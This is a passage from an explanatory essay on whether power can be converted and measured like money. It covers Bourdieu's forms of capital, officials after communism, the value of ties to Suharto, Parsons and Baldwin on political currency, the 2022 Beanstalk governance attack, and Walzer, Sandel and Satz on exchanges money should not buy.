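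This weakens Dahl's account of a passive business community and a university at the edge of politics. It doesn't quite show that business ran the city, because a mayor who wanted redevelopment would have courted the largest bank anyway. New Haven also may not have been typical. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a magazine review of Dahl's book, Dahl conceded that the city's long-standing two-party competition and unusually vigorous political leadership in the 1950s set it apart from other American cities.

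### Separate sources can convert, and a single source can fail to

Domhoff accepts Mann's four sources of power and also believes that one class dominates the United States through the economic network. These views are consistent because sources with different origins can end up in the same hands if their holders can convert one into another. European merchants did this when they lent kings money to raise larger armies, which protected the merchants' trade and sometimes conquered new markets for them. So even if the sources can't be reduced to one another, an agent with one of them may still be able to get the rest.

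A common origin doesn't guarantee easy conversion either. Nuclear bombers and rescue teams are both military power, and the same taxes may pay for both, but one may not be able to replace the other. Baldwin gives the example of the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. He points out that planes loaded with nuclear weapons might have been no help in rescuing it at short notice, however useful they were for deterring a nuclear attack. He therefore suggests speaking of different kinds of military power. Weapons built for striking first can even make a country worse at deterring an attack.

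## Bourdieu's convertible forms of capital

Bourdieu (1986), in *The Forms of Capital*, looked for the laws by which different kinds of advantage change into one another, as Russell had hoped social scientists would. For example, a banker's son may inherit his father's place in a club, an advantage distinct from money that money may have helped to create. Bourdieu proposed a common unit for these advantages and a principle of conservation, and he used "capital" and "power" interchangeably.

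Bourdieu came to the subject by studying why children from different social classes did unequally well at school. Economists who studied the returns to schooling counted fees and the cash value of time spent studying. He objected that they left out the most important investment, which parents make at home long before their child sits an exam.

### Economic, cultural, social and symbolic capital

Economic capital is anything its owner can turn into money immediately, such as shares or goods for sale. Cultural capital comes in three states. In the embodied state it is part of a person, like an educated accent or a trained ear. Acquiring it takes the person's own time, and Bourdieu compares it to a suntan, which nobody can get on someone else's behalf. Its holder can't sell it or leave it in a will, and it dies with him. (A trained AI model's weights, being easy to copy, have no such limit.)

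Cultural capital in its objectified state consists of things like books, paintings, instruments and machines. An owner can hand over a machine as easily as money, but not the ability to run it. A factory owner who lacks that ability has to hire people who have it, so engineers can profit from machines they don't own.

In its institutionalised state, cultural capital takes the form of academic qualifications. A graduate can rely on her certificate, while a self-taught person may have to prove herself at any moment. Competitive exams draw a sharp and lasting line between the last candidate to pass and the first to fail, even if a single mark separated them. Qualifications also let us speak of a conversion rate between cultural capital and money, because a given degree tends to command a given salary.

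Social capital is the resources a person can draw on through lasting relationships or membership of a group. How much she has depends on how many people she can mobilise and how much capital each of them has. She must maintain it with visits, gifts and favours. A title of nobility is social capital in institutional form.

Symbolic capital is any of these forms when other people mistake it for merit or rightful authority. A rich man's art collection, for example, may persuade his town that he has good judgement.

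These forms only roughly match the five resources. Economic capital is close to money, cultural capital to knowledge, and social and symbolic capital to influence. Chips would count as both economic capital and, like other machines, objectified cultural capital. Physical control of a place has no category of its own, and the essay has almost nothing on force.

### Labour-time as the common unit

Bourdieu holds that economic capital can be converted into all the other forms, but only through work. Money buys some things immediately, but it can't buy the kind of favour people do only for an old friend. That requires an existing friendship, which the friends must have kept up for years as if for its own sake. Delay is part of the conversion. A dinner guest who left cash on the table would be settling a debt. If he instead invites his hosts back in the spring, he remains grateful to them through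 the winter, and the relationship continues.

For Bourdieu, the time spent choosing a present with care turns money into an obligation, although on a narrow economic view that time is wasted because a banknote would do. Wealth becomes cultural capital in a similar way, by freeing up time. A family that doesn't need a child's wages can keep him at school for longer, and a paid tutor or a mother with spare time can start teaching him early.

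Bourdieu concludes that labour-time, "in the widest sense", is the universal equivalent of all the forms. A gain in one place always means a loss in another, and the total stays constant through every conversion, as energy does, if one counts both the labour-time already in the capital and the labour-time spent converting it. If a family's wealth represents 10,000 hours of past work, and the family spends all of it and 2,000 hours of visits and letters on building connections, those connections represent 12,000 hours. A chain of conversions that returns less money than went in fails the loop test, but its hours would still balance. He says that waste therefore has no meaning in a general science of such practices.

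The other forms of capital have economic capital at their root, but they work only as long as people, often including the holders, don't notice this. Bourdieu adds that the investment needn't be calculated, and that someone who cultivates a friendship out of real affection may get more from it than a schemer would.

### Hidden transfers lose more

From this need for disguise, Bourdieu draws his most useful claim, which is that whatever hides the economic side of a transfer also tends to increase the risk of loss. (One sentence in the English translation has loss and concealment varying "in inverse ratio", which would mean the opposite, but the next sentence and his examples make the meaning clear.)

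Recording a transfer makes it more secure but also lets people question it. A will names the heir and the sum, so a court can enforce it, but anyone who reads it can ask what the heir did to deserve the money. A favour creates no legal debt, so nobody can object to it as a purchase, but the recipient may turn out to be ungrateful.

A family has 400,000 euros to pass on to its only son (the numbers are invented). With an inheritance tax of 10%, an open bequest gives him 360,000. The parents can instead spend the whole sum on tutors, a good school and years of study without a job. He then has a 70% chance of passing a competitive exam that leads to a career worth an extra 400,000 over his lifetime. If he fails, his education is worth only 40,000 to him. The average result is 0.7 × 400,000 + 0.3 × 40,000 = 292,000. Schooling loses 27% on average, compared with 10% for the bequest, and in the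 worst case it loses 90%. The son also can't sell his diploma or leave it to his own children.

Now suppose voters come to resent large inheritances and the legislature raises the tax to 40%. The bequest shrinks to 240,000 and schooling becomes the better choice. Other families make the same calculation, so more graduates compete for the same posts, and the career might then be worth only 350,000. The average return on schooling falls to 257,000, still slightly more than the bequest. Bourdieu argues that the more the law obstructs open inheritance, the more hidden inheritance matters, and that diplomas lose value when many families convert money into them. Rich families also hedge by leaving some money directly and using their connections to help a child who did badly in exams.

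The trade-off has exceptions. A parent can hide a foreign bank account from the tax office at little cost. But the son has to keep the account secret, while he can display his diploma as something he earned. The trade-off seems to hold best when the disguise is meant to make an advantage look deserved.

### Whether anything could refute conservation

A physicist can test the conservation of energy by letting a falling weight drive a paddle in a tank of water and measuring the weight's fall and the water's temperature with separate instruments. A mismatch between the two would count against conservation. A similar test of Bourdieu's principle would need a count of the hours put in and a separate measure of the capital produced.

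Bourdieu calls the time spent acquiring cultural capital the "least inexact" measure of it, but then adjusts the time for its results. Early education at home counts as positive if it gives the child a head start at school, and as negative if teachers have to correct it. A thousand hours of learning a regional dialect from a grandmother might therefore count either way, depending on how the school treats dialect. An analyst has to know the outcome before deciding what the hours are worth, so the value assigned to them will always match the outcome.

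Without the adjustment, the principle looks false. Two candidates may each study for 5,000 hours and finish one mark apart, but only the one above the pass line gets the qualification. Bourdieu himself observes that the heir to a great name gets far more from an hour of socialising than an unknown person does, because people already want to know him. The profit from a skill also depends on how rare it is. Being able to read is very profitable among people who can't, and less so once they have learned, although the first reader's hours of study haven't changed.

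The essay is also inconsistent about waste. Bourdieu refers to "wasted time" in a child's upbringing and to losses "inherent in the conversion itself". If these losses are real, the concept of waste has meaning. Perhaps he meant only that spending which looks pointless to an economist often has a return the economist hasn't counted. He does warn readers about the "somewhat peremptory air" of his axioms. His account of gifts supports this narrower claim, and looking for hidden returns is good advice, but it is much weaker than a law under which costs and returns must balance.

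It is also unclear what the forms have in common. Bourdieu defines capital as accumulated labour, which describes where it came from but not what it can do. Blunden (2004), in *Bourdieu on Status, Class and Culture*, a self-published review of Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1979), complains that Bourdieu never spells out the concept that persists across the forms. Blunden doesn't think a neat definition is necessary, and suggests that capital is any resource that lets a person exercise or resist domination. That seems a fair reading, but it makes labour-time a poor unit for measuring capital, because people can put years of work into a skill that gives them no power over anyone.

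### Rates as something to fight over

Bourdieu's theory is easier to defend without the comparison to energy. In a passage from *Distinction* that Blunden quotes, Bourdieu writes that the exchange rates between forms of capital vary with the balance of power between their holders, and that these rates are one of the main things the holders fight over. He calls placing everyone on a single scale "extremely difficult", and extremely dangerous when someone does it without realising.

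Laws can change the rates at which forms of capital convert into one another, unlike the rate at which work turns into heat. Reserving senior civil service posts for graduates, for example, raises the value of a degree relative to money, while letting ministers appoint whomever they like lowers it. Professors and business owners are therefore likely to support different laws, each group favoring those that raise the value of what it already has.

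On this view, conversion rates can change without contradicting the theory, so an analyst has to find out what the rates are in each place and period. The theory doesn't predict which side will win. It also allows large holders of a resource to change the rate at which they convert it, whereas the loop test assumes fixed rates.

In *Forms of Capital*, a volume of his lectures from March to May 1984, Bourdieu (2024) compares capital to trumps in a card game. Capital exists and works only in relation to a field, which is an area of social life with its own rules and rewards, such as the art world or a university. Similarly, a hand full of hearts is strong when hearts are trumps but may be worthless in the next deal. In Eastern Europe, the kinds of capital that mattered changed when communist rule collapsed in 1989.

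### Communist officials after 1989

Under communism, a high post in the party or the state brought housing, influence and control over factories. When the regimes began to fail, the sociologists Elemér Hankiss and Jadwiga Staniszkis predicted that officials would use their posts to acquire state property cheaply and become the new capitalists. Staniszkis called this "political capitalism".

Eyal, Szelenyi and Townsley started from the same hypothesis in *Making Capitalism Without Capitalists*, but abandoned it in the case of Central Europe after examining their survey data. They adapt Bourdieu's theory to a period of rapid change by treating each person as holding a portfolio of capitals and trying to exchange those losing value for those gaining it. Only 1–2% of the managers who ran larger firms in Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic in 1993 had been party or state functionaries in 1988.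 In Russia the figure was about 10%.

Borocz and Rona-Tas (1995), in *Small leap forward*, report a much larger share of former functionaries. They surveyed the top managers of the companies with the highest turnover in Hungary, Poland and Russia, and compared them with the business elite of 1988. About a third of the new elite in Hungary and Poland were former functionaries, and the share in Russia was much higher. But their definition of a functionary included party members in top state positions and, presumably, some factory managers who had held party office on the side. When they looked at main occupations instead, they found that most newcomers to the elite had risen from the second rank of company management.

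Both analyses suggest that political office had lost value. Borocz and Rona-Tas found that former functionaries made up a smaller share of the heads of state firms in 1993 than in 1988, and that their share was lowest in companies that had been private from the start. Experience of running a private business had become more of an advantage, although most of the new elite still had none. The two analyses aren't fully independent, since Borocz and Rona-Tas thank Eyal for helping to prepare their data.

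Running a firm is also different from owning it. Almost half of the Hungarian chief executives whom Eyal and colleagues interviewed in 1993 owned some business property, compared with 20% in Poland and the Czech Republic. About half of these owners had stakes in firms other than the ones they managed, often small subcontractors that could draw income from the firm the executive ran. About a quarter of the Hungarian managers owned part of the firm they ran, but typically no more than 10% of it, and such ownership was negligible in firms with 100 or more employees. Private ownership had grown substantially in small and medium-sized Hungarian firms by 1996, so the 1993 figures may reflect an early stage of the process.

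Party office mainly benefited people who also had other resources. Eyal and colleagues found that well-educated technical managers did best, and they suggest that such people could turn old party contacts into business networks. Officials who had only their political standing tended to lose out, and many of the most senior retired early. A single conversion rate for "office into wealth" would therefore be misleading.

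Eyal and colleagues offer a political explanation for the low figures. Hankiss and Staniszkis had given their warnings early enough for journalists, members of parliament and the police to watch the sale of state property, which made it hard for officials to simply take it. In Russia, where the government tightly controlled radio and television, officials did better. This fits Bourdieu's claim that an open transfer of privilege invites challenge, but it also weakens the evidence. As Eyal and colleagues admit, officials who got rich had good reason to hide it from an interviewer, and some had probably left office for business before 1988.

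The 1–2% is also a poor measure of how often officials succeeded, because it is the share of managers who had been officials. The share of officials who became managers could be very different. If a country had 1,000 officials and 10,000 managers, and 150 of the managers were former officials, they would make up 1.5% of the managers but 15% of the officials. The early retirements do suggest that many officials failed to convert their positions. To find the actual rate, researchers would have to start with a list of officials and trace what each owned several years later.

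### What ties to Suharto were worth

Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* comes closer to putting a price on a connection. In Indonesia, President Suharto had held power for decades, and businesses run by his children and friends had done very well. The paper measured how far the share prices of such companies fell when investors heard that Suharto might be ill. Comparing profits instead could mislead, because well-connected owners may simply be better at business.

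Fisman measured connections with an index by the Castle Group, a consulting firm in Jakarta. Its consultants had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 according to how much their profits depended on political ties. The groups included 79 publicly traded companies. Fisman searched news reports from 1995 to 1997 and identified six episodes in which rumours about Suharto's health reached the market. In all six, the more dependent companies did worse than the less dependent.

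The difference was larger when the rumour was more serious. Fisman judged seriousness by how far the Jakarta index fell after adjusting for movements in other Asian markets. Across the six episodes, the correlation between this fall and the penalty for being connected was 0.98. From the pooled data, he estimated that each step up the scale lowered a company's share return by 0.19 percentage points, plus 0.28 points for every 1% that the index fell.

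Fisman had to extrapolate from the rumours to estimate the effect of Suharto's death. In August 1997 he asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the index would have dropped if Suharto had died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20%. The penalty per step would then be 0.19 + 0.28 × 20, or about 5.8 points. Four steps separate the least connected companies from the most connected, so the gap between them would be about 23 percentage points.

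The evidence that an effect exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. Fisman found no link between connections and share returns in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in 1997, or after large falls on the American market, which suggests that connected companies weren't simply more sensitive to bad news of any kind. But the 23-point figure depends on consultants' opinions, bankers' guesses and an extrapolation that he describes as "quite far out of sample". Suharto's actual fall in May 1998 wasn't a clear test, because it coincided with riots, a currency collapse and an international rescue package, and an ally succeeded him.

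Political connections may be worth less where power is less concentrated. Fisman cites a study by Brian Roberts of share prices after the American senator Henry Jackson died unexpectedly. Shares in companies with ties to Jackson fell and shares in companies with ties to his successor rose, but the effects were small, presumably because each company had many other connections.

Fisman estimates how much a political connection is worth to a firm that already has one. He doesn't measure what the firm gave up to get it, whether money, favours or years of loyalty. He points out that companies may have to spend so much on winning political favours that they are no more profitable than their rivals. In his sample, the most connected companies earned an average return of 5% on their assets, the same as the average for the whole sample.

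## Power as a circulating medium like money

Indonesian companies with ties to Suharto lost value when rumours spread about his health, because those ties were worth only what people expected him to deliver. Money also depends on expectations. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it from her. In two articles published in 1963, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons based a theory of power on this feature of money. He argued that power circulates through a political system much as money circulates through an economy, and that it can grow or collapse with people's confidence in it. If politics had such a currency, an analyst could use it as a common measure to compare different political resources.

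### Four media

Parsons asked how one person or group can get another to act as it wishes. He identified four "generalised media" for doing so.

| Medium | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Offers something in return | A city pays a contractor to mend a road |
| Power | Calls on a binding obligation, with penalties behind it | A tax office sends a resident a demand |
| Influence | Persuades people who trust the source | A doctor tells a town that its water is safe |
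| Value commitments | Appeals to what people already think is right | A pastor reminds his congregation to feed the hungry |

A medium is generalised if its holder doesn't have to decide in advance what to use it for. A banknote, for example, can buy bread today or a bus ticket next week. Parsons's "power" is a resource that an office-holder possesses and uses, which is narrower than the ability to bring about outcomes.

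*On the Concept of Influence* (Parsons, 1963) describes influence as a medium for persuading people without giving them particular information. Patients who take a doctor's advice without reading the medical studies accept her word much as a shopkeeper accepts a banknote. The backing for influence is solidarity, since people are most likely to trust someone who is "one of us". Parsons thought influence could also expand through a kind of credit. For example, when well-known people lend their names to a new charity, it can persuade donors none of them has met.

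Scott (2020), who builds his own classification of power partly on this scheme, calls Parsons's work on it incomplete and inconsistent.

### How confidence could create power

Parsons developed the theory in reply to Mills's *The Power Elite*. According to the political scientist James Read in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011), Parsons complained that Mills saw power only as something one group has at another's expense. Parsons thought that power, like wealth, may be unequally divided but must first be produced, and that a society produces it to mobilise its resources for shared goals.

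He modeled this production on banking. Suppose banks must keep 20% of their deposits in reserve and someone deposits $10 million. The bank lends out $8 million, the borrower spends it, and whoever receives it deposits it again. A second bank can then lend $6.4 million, and so on. In the end, the banks hold $50 million in deposits and have $40 million in loans outstanding. The depositors can all spend their money, as long as they don't all ask for it at once.

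In politics, citizens make a deposit when they vote for or join a party. Its leaders can then commit the government to things that no voter specifically authorised. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Because enough people felt that something had to be done and accepted new obligations, the government could do things it could not have done before. When leaders and officials only carry out routine tasks, the total amount of power stays the same and one person's gain is another's loss, as in an economy without net investment.

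The process can also run backwards. A bank fails if too many depositors panic, and a government loses power if citizens withdraw their trust. Parsons saw such a collapse in McCarthyism, the 1950s campaign of accusations against supposed communists in American public life. He thought it reduced the total amount of political power as well as shifting it from some people to others.

If Parsons is right, the total amount of power can change, so his comparison with money contradicts Russell's comparison with energy. But this point is less original than Parsons supposed. He claimed that Dahl, Lasswell and Kaplan had all treated power as a fixed quantity, but Baldwin shows that their definitions do not imply this. For example, if Robinson Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each man gains power over the other's movements.

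Baldwin considers the banking comparison Parsons's most provocative suggestion, but he corrects the common belief that a bank can lend more than people have deposited with it. Credit expands only if borrowers' payments come back into the banking system as new deposits. Political power needs a similar return flow to expand. A president who uses his support to set up a new agency adds to the government's power if the agency's head then backs the government, but not if she uses the post to build a rival faction.

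Power can also suffer inflation. If everyone in a city put on a police uniform, the real officers would find it much harder to direct traffic. Baldwin adds that more uniforms don't always have this effect. If the number of officers grows only as fast as the population, each may have as much power as before.

### Deutsch's currency and Coleman's missing one

The political scientist Karl Deutsch developed his version of the theory with Parsons. He described power as the currency that makes it easier to exchange "more-or-less enforceable decisions for more-or-less dependable support". In the simplest case, a household supports a ruler in return for a particular decision, which Deutsch compared to barter. In a more developed system, people give the government general loyalty, even when they dislike some of its policies, and the government takes on general responsibility. Deutsch thought this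 loyalty and responsibility worked as a currency.

In *Political Money*, the sociologist James Coleman (1970) emphasizes how little politics resembles a modern economy. He points out that economies have moved from barter to bank deposits and credit, while the basic institutions of democracy go back to Greece and Rome. He asks which differences between money and political power are intrinsic and which are accidents of history, because people might be able to invent institutions that remove the accidental ones.

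One of his examples shows how private promises can become money. In the late eighteenth century, manufacturers in Lancashire, in northern England, often paid one another with bills of exchange, which were written debts due some months later. If a weaver owed money to a cotton spinner, the spinner could sign the weaver's bill and use it to pay a machine maker, who could sign it and pass it on in turn. Every holder guaranteed the bill, and local businesses accepted these bills more freely than Bank of England notes. Only wages still had to be paid in coin.

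Political favours seldom pass through as many hands as Lancashire bills of exchange did. A senator who owes a colleague a vote may well return the favour, but the colleague would struggle to transfer that promise to a third senator. The third would have to trust the first, with whom he had never dealt, to vote his way on legislation nobody had yet drafted. The Lancashire bills were easier to pass on because each signature made the debt safer and everyone knew what it was worth in pounds.

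Coleman also observes that modern political power belongs to an office rather than a person or a bloodline. A minister can't take her ministry's powers with her when she leaves, or pass them to a friend. If she threatens to resign unless she gets her way, she is using personal power, which works only if others value having her in the post. Even then, she can make the threat only a few times.

### Baldwin's three objections

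Baldwin's critique starts from his distinction between money and purchasing power. If political power is a relation, its economic counterpart is purchasing power, and whether anything in politics functions as money is a separate question. Parsons and Deutsch call power itself the medium, and so merge the ability to get results with one of the means of getting them.

He next objects that what Parsons and Deutsch call a currency is still barter. They classify a political exchange by how specific it is, so that a vote in return for a new bridge is barter, while general loyalty in return for general leadership is not. But economists classify exchanges by whether they are direct. Swapping an apple for an orange is barter, and so is swapping a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods, which is bigger and vaguer but still direct. Goods start to become money when people accept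 them in order to pass them on. A government that receives its citizens' loyalty uses it directly, and can't use it to buy something from another government.

The third objection is the most serious for anyone who hopes for a single measure of power. Baldwin imagines an economy with 500,000 goods and no money. Each good has 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good, so there are about 125 billion exchange rates, counting each pair once. If people agree to state all prices in one good, such as gold or rice, they need only 499,999 prices. Baldwin argues that a medium of exchange cannot work without this prior agreement, because nobody can sensibly accept something for later trade without a way to judge what it will buy. If power is like money except that nobody can measure it, then it lacks half of what makes money useful.

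Parsons admitted that power is harder to measure than money and attributed this to power's hierarchical character. Baldwin thinks political resources such as soldiers, tanks and votes are as easy to count as pigs and dollars, but that people haven't agreed on a single political resource in which to express the value of the rest. He speculates that prehistoric people found political power easier to measure than money, if they agreed that physical strength was the test of it.

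Baldwin probably overstates the importance of consensus. A parliament could declare that a cabinet seat is worth 40,000 votes, but the figure would mean little unless people could trade one for the other at about that rate. In addition, one price per good reproduces all 125 billion exchange rates only if those rates pass the loop test. No traders keep the rates between cabinet seats and reputations consistent, so even a universally accepted unit might give the same resource several conflicting values.

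### Badges, uniforms and titles

Baldwin suggests that the symbols of legitimate office are the nearest political counterpart to money. They include titles, badges, uniforms, identity cards, crowns, votes and rooms in public buildings. A symbol's legitimacy corresponds to a currency's acceptability. Like a banknote, a police uniform works because of how other people respond to it, so an impostor who puts one on can give orders, at least for a while.

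Symbols of office also change hands in a kind of exchange. In a western, a townsman pins a sheriff's badge on John Wayne and expects him to deal with the bandits. The American people, who jointly own the White House, let a president live there in return for his services. These symbols also save time and trouble by helping drivers tell whether a man waving his arms at a crossroads is a policeman.

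A sheriff's badge is much less general than a dollar. It lets him arrest a bandit in his own county, but not set a tax or command a ship. Baldwin thinks these narrow limits may help protect limited government. Under a totalitarian regime, membership of the ruling party can give someone power over others at home, in shops and on the street, which comes much closer to a general political currency. Coleman regarded the lack of political money as a defect, but Baldwin suspects people might not want it even if they could have it.

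### Force, hierarchy and consent

Parsons and Deutsch compared physical force to gold. On this view, a government keeps force in reserve for a showdown, as a bank once kept gold, while its ordinary business depends on confidence. Baldwin replies that economists had long rejected the idea that gold gives money its value. Gold stopped being legal tender in the United States in 1933, and people kept using dollars. The comparison also risks reviving the idea that force is the basis of all other power.

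The French sociologist François Chazel objected from almost the opposite side. In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* (1964), he argued that power is a concrete capacity that rests on command of force and exists before any law recognises it. He also denied that power is an instrument like money, because it establishes a relation of superior to subordinate, like that between a sergeant and a conscript. By contrast, two people who trade with each other may part as equals.

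The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought Parsons had replaced one partisan view with another. In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, Giddens (1968) accuses him of dismissing or ignoring most of the issues raised by theories that stress coercion. Giddens wanted to know how people come to share values and what keeps them in agreement. Suppose an army conquers a province and runs its schools for fifty years. By then most inhabitants may sincerely accept its rule. A theory that starts from their confidence would treat the rulers' power as a sound currency and leave out how they obtained it.

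Parsons's theory does have a place for coercion. According to Read, Parsons held that banks couldn't lend unless courts enforced repayment, and that governments couldn't pursue collective goals unless they could enforce the law. Even if Chazel is right that force came first, Hume's point about the sultan's guards still applies. *Confrontations and Controversies in the Theory of Talcott Parsons* (Gerhardt, 2017) also rejects the broader charge that Parsons was a conservative who put consensus above conflict to the detriment of individual freedom.

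These replies don't settle who benefits when power grows. Read compares Parsons to an economist who can track national income but has nothing to say about the median household. He cites Mann's account of the first states, around 3000 BC, which draws partly on Parsons's idea that cooperation creates power. Mann suggests that ordinary people lost heavily because they could no longer leave. Parsons's theory therefore fits an oligarchy as well as a democracy. It also treats power as a possession of the whole system, so we can't use it to work out what one person could do with a share of that power, or how much money the share would bring.

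### Votes with a market price

Most countries forbid citizens from selling their votes, but investors buy and sell votes in companies. An ordinary share combines a claim on the company's profits with a vote at its meetings. Some companies also issue shares that carry the same claim but no vote. If the voting share costs $110 and the non-voting share costs $100, the vote costs $10, a premium of 10%.

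The premium for voting shares varies by country. The economist Luigi Zingales found in the 1990s that voting shares on the Milan stock exchange cost on average about 82% more than non-voting ones, compared with roughly 10% in the United States. The usual explanation is that control is worth more where the people who hold it can more easily take benefits that other shareholders don't get, such as by having the company buy from a firm their family owns at a high price.

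A vote's value also depends on who holds the others. Suppose two rivals in a company with 100 votes hold 49 each and a third shareholder holds the other two. Each rival needs those two votes for a majority and may pay a lot for them. If one rival already had 51, the same two votes would be worth almost nothing to anyone seeking control. Money therefore converts into corporate power, but at no standard rate per vote.

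Here power has the measure of value that Baldwin found missing in politics, but that measure is money. The investor buys votes with dollars, which can also buy many other things. Being tradable has made power a commodity, but it is still far from a currency, because she can't pay her grocer in votes, and her votes in a shipping company give her no say in a bank.

### Beanstalk's borrowed majority

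Some organisations run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and give people votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold or deposit. Software counts the votes and can carry out the result without any official's approval. Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, worked this way until an attacker bought control of it in April 2022.

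1. The attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer the project's funds to the attacker. Under an emergency rule, a proposal could take effect after a day if two-thirds of the votes supported it.
2. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans. These need no collateral, because the software cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it.
3. The attacker exchanged the money for tokens that Beanstalk accepted as deposits. Depositors received votes immediately, so the attacker now had more than two-thirds of them.
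4. The attacker passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans, all in the same transaction.

Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept less than half. The conversion from money to control was almost instant, required hardly any of the attacker's own money, and didn't depend on confidence in the way Parsons described. Nobody had to believe that the attacker had a right to govern Beanstalk, because the software only counted votes. Confidence still mattered to everyone else, and Beanstalk's currency lost most of its value within hours.

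Someone who buys a majority of a large company can't normally do this. Buying the shares takes time and drives up their price, and courts can punish an owner who loots the company at other shareholders' expense. The buyer also still owns the shares, so she loses money if the company collapses. Beanstalk's attacker held a majority for seconds and had no financial stake in the project afterwards. Investors can also separate votes from financial risk, though more slowly, by borrowing a company's shares just before the date that sets who may vote.

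The same danger is one good reason to make offices non-transferable. If a judge could sell her post, the highest bidder might be a defendant with a case before her, who would need the post only long enough to rule on his own case. Whoever appointed the judge chose her for her training and character, and a sale would undo that choice. It could also destroy some of the power the buyer was paying for, since many people obey a court because of how its judges were chosen.

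The last effect isn't inevitable. The French monarchy sold judgeships for centuries, and buyers could often leave them to their sons, yet people kept taking their disputes to those courts. A buyer who expected to keep an office for life and pass it on had some reason to protect its standing. The French case suggests that the ban on transferring offices is not, in Coleman's terms, intrinsic to political power, and that quick resale and short tenure are more dangerous than the payment itself.

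Organisations that use token votes have adopted similar protections. Some count only tokens that a voter held before the proposal appeared, and others require voters to lock up their tokens for months. Both rules stop anyone from buying a vote with a flash loan, and they make votes less like money. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, a vote could no longer move its funds automatically. A group of members who jointly held the keys had to carry out the decision.

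## What money is not allowed to buy

Beanstalk's members blocked one way of turning money into control only after an attacker had used it to rob them. Most societies ban many such exchanges in advance. Even a rich citizen cannot lawfully buy a court verdict or a neighbour's vote. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer built a theory of justice around prohibitions like these in *Spheres of Justice* (1983).

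### Monopoly and dominance

Walzer holds that each social good should be distributed by its own principle, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the sick, honours to those who deserve them, and luxuries to anyone willing to pay. He calls the area where each principle applies a sphere.

Someone who holds nearly all of one good has a monopoly on it. A good is dominant if having it also brings goods from other spheres. A family that owns every vineyard in a valley has a monopoly on the local wine. If owning the vineyards also gets the family's children into parliament and its sick members to the front of the hospital queue, vineyards are dominant. Walzer thinks reformers should attack dominance first. He doesn't object to persuasive politicians holding most of the political power, but he calls it tyranny when they use that power to obtain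 other goods.

The obvious alternative to limiting what money can buy is to give everyone the same amount of it. *On complex equality* (Arneson, 2016) describes the version Walzer rejected, in which incomes are equal and everything is for sale, including votes, school places and jury verdicts. Walzer thought that any attempt to keep money equal would end in state tyranny. Arneson replies that there is no need to put everything up for sale, since equal incomes don't require a market in votes. He seems right, and a society could try to equalise money and limit its uses at the same time.

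Walzer limits money mainly through blocked exchanges, which are trades that law or morality forbids. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of his chapter on money, lists some of the things he says money may not buy, including human beings, votes, officials' decisions, criminal justice, freedom of speech and religion, the right to marry, the right to leave the community, and exemption from military service or jury duty.

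A perfect block would set a conversion rate to zero and leave many bundles of the two goods unranked. Walzer wants this. If Ann holds an office, Ben has a fortune, and neither can obtain what the other has, neither stands above the other overall. Harless and Pancs reach a similar idea in an economic model where people lose social status if someone else surpasses them in every good. Norms that forbid trade between groups of goods help prevent that loss.

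Walzer's scheme of blocking conversions between goods produces rough equality only if different people do well in different spheres. Blocks can't guarantee that, because one person may be rich, eloquent and learned without having converted anything, while another has little money, eloquence or learning.

### Why block a sale?

The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that a sale can corrupt the thing sold. In *What Money Shouldn't Buy* (2003), he raises the question for human organs, eggs and sperm, patents on genes, and for-profit schools. In a later essay in the Boston Review, he starts with friendship. You can pay people to collect your post or listen to your troubles, but a hired friend isn't a real one. But a kidney works just as well after a sale, so Sandel's argument against selling kidneys has to be about how people ought to treat the human body.

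No law is needed to stop people from buying friendship, because money can't buy it, even for a criminal with a billion dollars. A vote is more like a kidney, because it still works after it is bought. A bought vote counts as much as any other, so only law, custom and the design of elections stop people from converting money into votes.

The philosopher Debra Satz doubts that corruption is the main problem. In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, her reply to Sandel in Boston Review, she points out that a believer can buy a bible without thinking the price expresses its worth. Giving cash as a present may be tasteless, but that is hardly a reason to forbid it. She worries more about lobbyists buying political influence, because she considers it unfair.

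In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Satz (2010) judges a market by its participants and its results. She asks whether participants understand what they are agreeing to and whether some are desperate enough to accept almost any terms. She also asks whether the market does extreme harm to individuals, or to the conditions that let people deal with one another as equals. She describes the *Titanic* as a ship on which passengers could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. Passengers had poor information because they believed the ship was unsinkable, and those without a guaranteed place risked drowning.

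Satz gives two reasons against letting people sell their votes. The first is that the poor would be much more likely to sell than the rich, so a market would concentrate power in a few hands. The second would apply even if the rich didn't buy up the votes. Voting, unlike shopping, is supposed to follow a shared discussion of the common good.

The economist Alvin Roth's *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) treats people's distaste for a transaction as a constraint on market designers as real as the limits of technology, and mostly leaves aside whether the distaste is justified. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60% to 40% for a law that stopped restaurants from selling horsemeat, which had nothing to do with food safety. What people find repugnant also changes over time. Lending at interest was once widely repugnant and is now ordinary, while indentured servitude was once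 a common way to pay for passage to America and is now illegal.

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject most of these limits. In Cato Unbound's *If You May Do It for Free*, they argue that "anything you may permissibly do for free, you may permissibly do for money". They agree that nobody may sell slaves or nuclear weapons, but only because nobody may have them. They also accept that selling an ordinary item can be wrong in special cases, such as when a customer in a murderous rage wants a baseball bat.

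Their principle is persuasive where each transaction stands alone, like paying someone to wait in a queue, but less so for votes. A citizen may vote for her neighbour's favourite candidate as a favour, so the principle suggests that she may also do it for $50. Satz argues that we should judge general practices, not single acts. One such sale would change nothing, but if millions of poor citizens sold their votes, a few buyers could choose the government. A defender of the sale might propose limiting how many votes one person may buy. That would help, but the limit would itself partly prevent people from turning money into power.

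### Prices, black markets and substitutes

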